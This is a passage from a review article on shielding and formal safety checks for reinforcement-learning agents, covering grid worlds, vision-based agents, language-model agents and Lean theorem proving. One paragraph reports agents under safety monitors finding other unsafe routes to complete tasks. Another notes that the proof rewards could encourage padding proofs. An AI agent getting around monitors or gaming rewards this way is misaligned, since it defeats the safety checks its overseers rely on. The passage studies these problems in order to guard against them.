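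They also extended a popular collection of grid worlds with slippery tiles and moving opponents. A program writes the formal model for these grids, so the model and the environment match. In one test, an agent had to reach a goal without an opponent catching it. The shielded agent quickly learned to do so, while the unshielded agent kept getting caught throughout training.

For other environments, the user still has to write the model and a function that maps each observation to one of the model's states. Pranger and Könighofer acknowledge that the library is also limited to small state spaces because it stores every state separately. They plan to add symbolic model checking, which describes whole sets of states with compact formulas. Marzari and colleagues likewise find that researchers have demonstrated shields mainly in small, discrete environments, so the review's "billions of states"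 is the upper end of what is possible, not normal practice.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) presents a different method that needs no complete model. An option is a course of action that lasts several steps, such as driving to the next junction. The method uses signals from a logic-based shield, which checks only one step ahead, to train an estimator that predicts whether a whole option will end safely. In simulated city navigation, training was considerably safer than with the one-step shield, and the agents did equally well at the task. Because the estimator learns from experience, it can't offer the certainty of a winning region.

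### Agents that see images

There are about 10¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ possible 84 × 84-pixel greyscale images with 256 shades per pixel. No program can analyse these one by one, so the shield has to work on a simpler state, such as the positions of the objects in an image.

In a simulator, the shield can read these positions directly. When the Snake agents trained with a deep network, the network received the map, the snakes and the apples as image-like layers, while the shield used the exact positions from the game. A real robot has no such source, so another program has to find the objects in its camera images. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues describe earlier work that trained such a detector and allowed for its errors in the safety constraints. The guarantee then covers only what the detector reports, and only while its errors stay within that allowance. As the 2025 review points out, a shield can keep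 the agent out of every state labelled "collision", but it can't ensure that a vision system has recognised the obstacle.

### Agents that work in language

Language-model agents choose actions such as sending an email or calling a program, and their situation includes everything they have read so far. Most current language models are transformers, a type of network whose verification Marzari and colleagues identify as an open problem. Transformers handle histories of varying length, and their internal operations break the assumptions behind many existing verification tools.

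*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing safety requirements for agents built on large language models. Writing the requirements is already difficult, and a shield built from a mistranslated requirement would reliably enforce the wrong rule. On one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

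Monitoring agents while they act is the most developed approach. In one study of household agents, it reduced unsafe actions by 65 per cent, but its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. In another study, where agents used software tools to carry out customers' requests, monitors blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions. Yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The bank's chatbot had a similar problem with only a shield. Adding rewards for progress solved it, and might also solve it for language-model agents.

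Dantas and colleagues give most of their main findings the lowest certainty rating because each rests on one or two studies in a narrow area. Their review also sorts checks by whether they happen before, during or after the agent carries out a plan, and has no category for training. *LogicGuard* (2025) is typical in that it uses existing OpenAI models through an online interface instead of retraining them. It improves their plans in simulated household tasks and Minecraft with critics based on temporal logic.

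There is very little evidence on training language-model agents with rewards or restrictions computed from a formal model of states and actions. The best results come from mathematics, where a wrong step does no harm.

### Rewarding the steps of a proof

Lean is a programming language and proof checker. A proof in Lean is a series of commands called tactics, each of which turns the current goal into simpler ones or completes it. If the state is the proof so far and the action is the next tactic, Lean's rules determine exactly which actions are valid. The formal model is then the environment itself, so the model can't be wrong. The number of possible proofs doesn't matter, because Lean checks only the steps the agent has written.

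Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, used these checks to train two language models with 7 billion parameters each. For every theorem, the model writes four proofs. Each proof earns 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 otherwise, and each tactic also earns a reward:

- 1 if Lean accepts the whole proof.
- −0.05 if the proof fails but the tactic comes before the first error.
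- −0.1 if the tactic contains the first error or comes after it.

The program subtracts the average result of the four proofs from each tactic's reward. If one proof in four succeeds, its tactics receive 0.75, valid tactics in the failed proofs receive −0.30, and the other tactics in those proofs receive −0.35. The extra rewards are most useful when all four proofs fail. Scoring only whole proofs would then produce four identical results and no training signal, whereas the tactic rewards still favour the steps before the first error.

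The table shows the percentage of theorems that each model proved within 64 attempts on two sets of test problems.

| Model and test | Before this training | Reward for whole proofs only | Reward for proofs and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean, MiniF2F | 56.7 | 57.9 | 59.2 |
| STP-Lean, ProofNet | 19.1 | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek-Prover, MiniF2F | 57.2 | 57.4 | 57.8 |
| DeepSeek-Prover, ProofNet | 17.7 | 17.6 | 18.5 |

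The tactic rewards helped in three of the four comparisons, by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points. These gains are small, but they required almost no extra work because Lean was already checking the proofs. Tactic rewards alone were not enough. With only those rewards, STP-Lean scored 56.8 per cent on MiniF2F and 17.9 per cent on ProofNet.

Kim and Yun relate their rewards to potential-based shaping. The ideal potential of an unfinished proof would be the probability that the model will complete it correctly, which falls to zero at the first error. They use this idea to guide the design and don't claim that it guarantees the best policy stays the same, and the shaping theorem doesn't cover their rewards. With a true potential and no discount, the extra rewards would add up to the same total for every proof of a given theorem. Here, the tactics of an accepted ten-step proof earn 10 in total and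 those of a five-step proof earn 5. This could encourage the model to pad its proofs with extra steps, although their average length stayed stable in training.

Lean also can't determine whether a valid step helps complete the proof. In one failed attempt at a problem from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, the model substituted particular numbers into an equation nine times, then called a tactic for integer arithmetic that could not handle the remaining goal. Only that last tactic received the larger penalty. The substitutions received the smaller one because they were valid, even though they made no progress. Lean detects errors as a crash sensor detects U, but finding the dead ends that come before an error would require the kind of backward analysis that finds c on the hillside, and the space of possible proofs is far too large for that.
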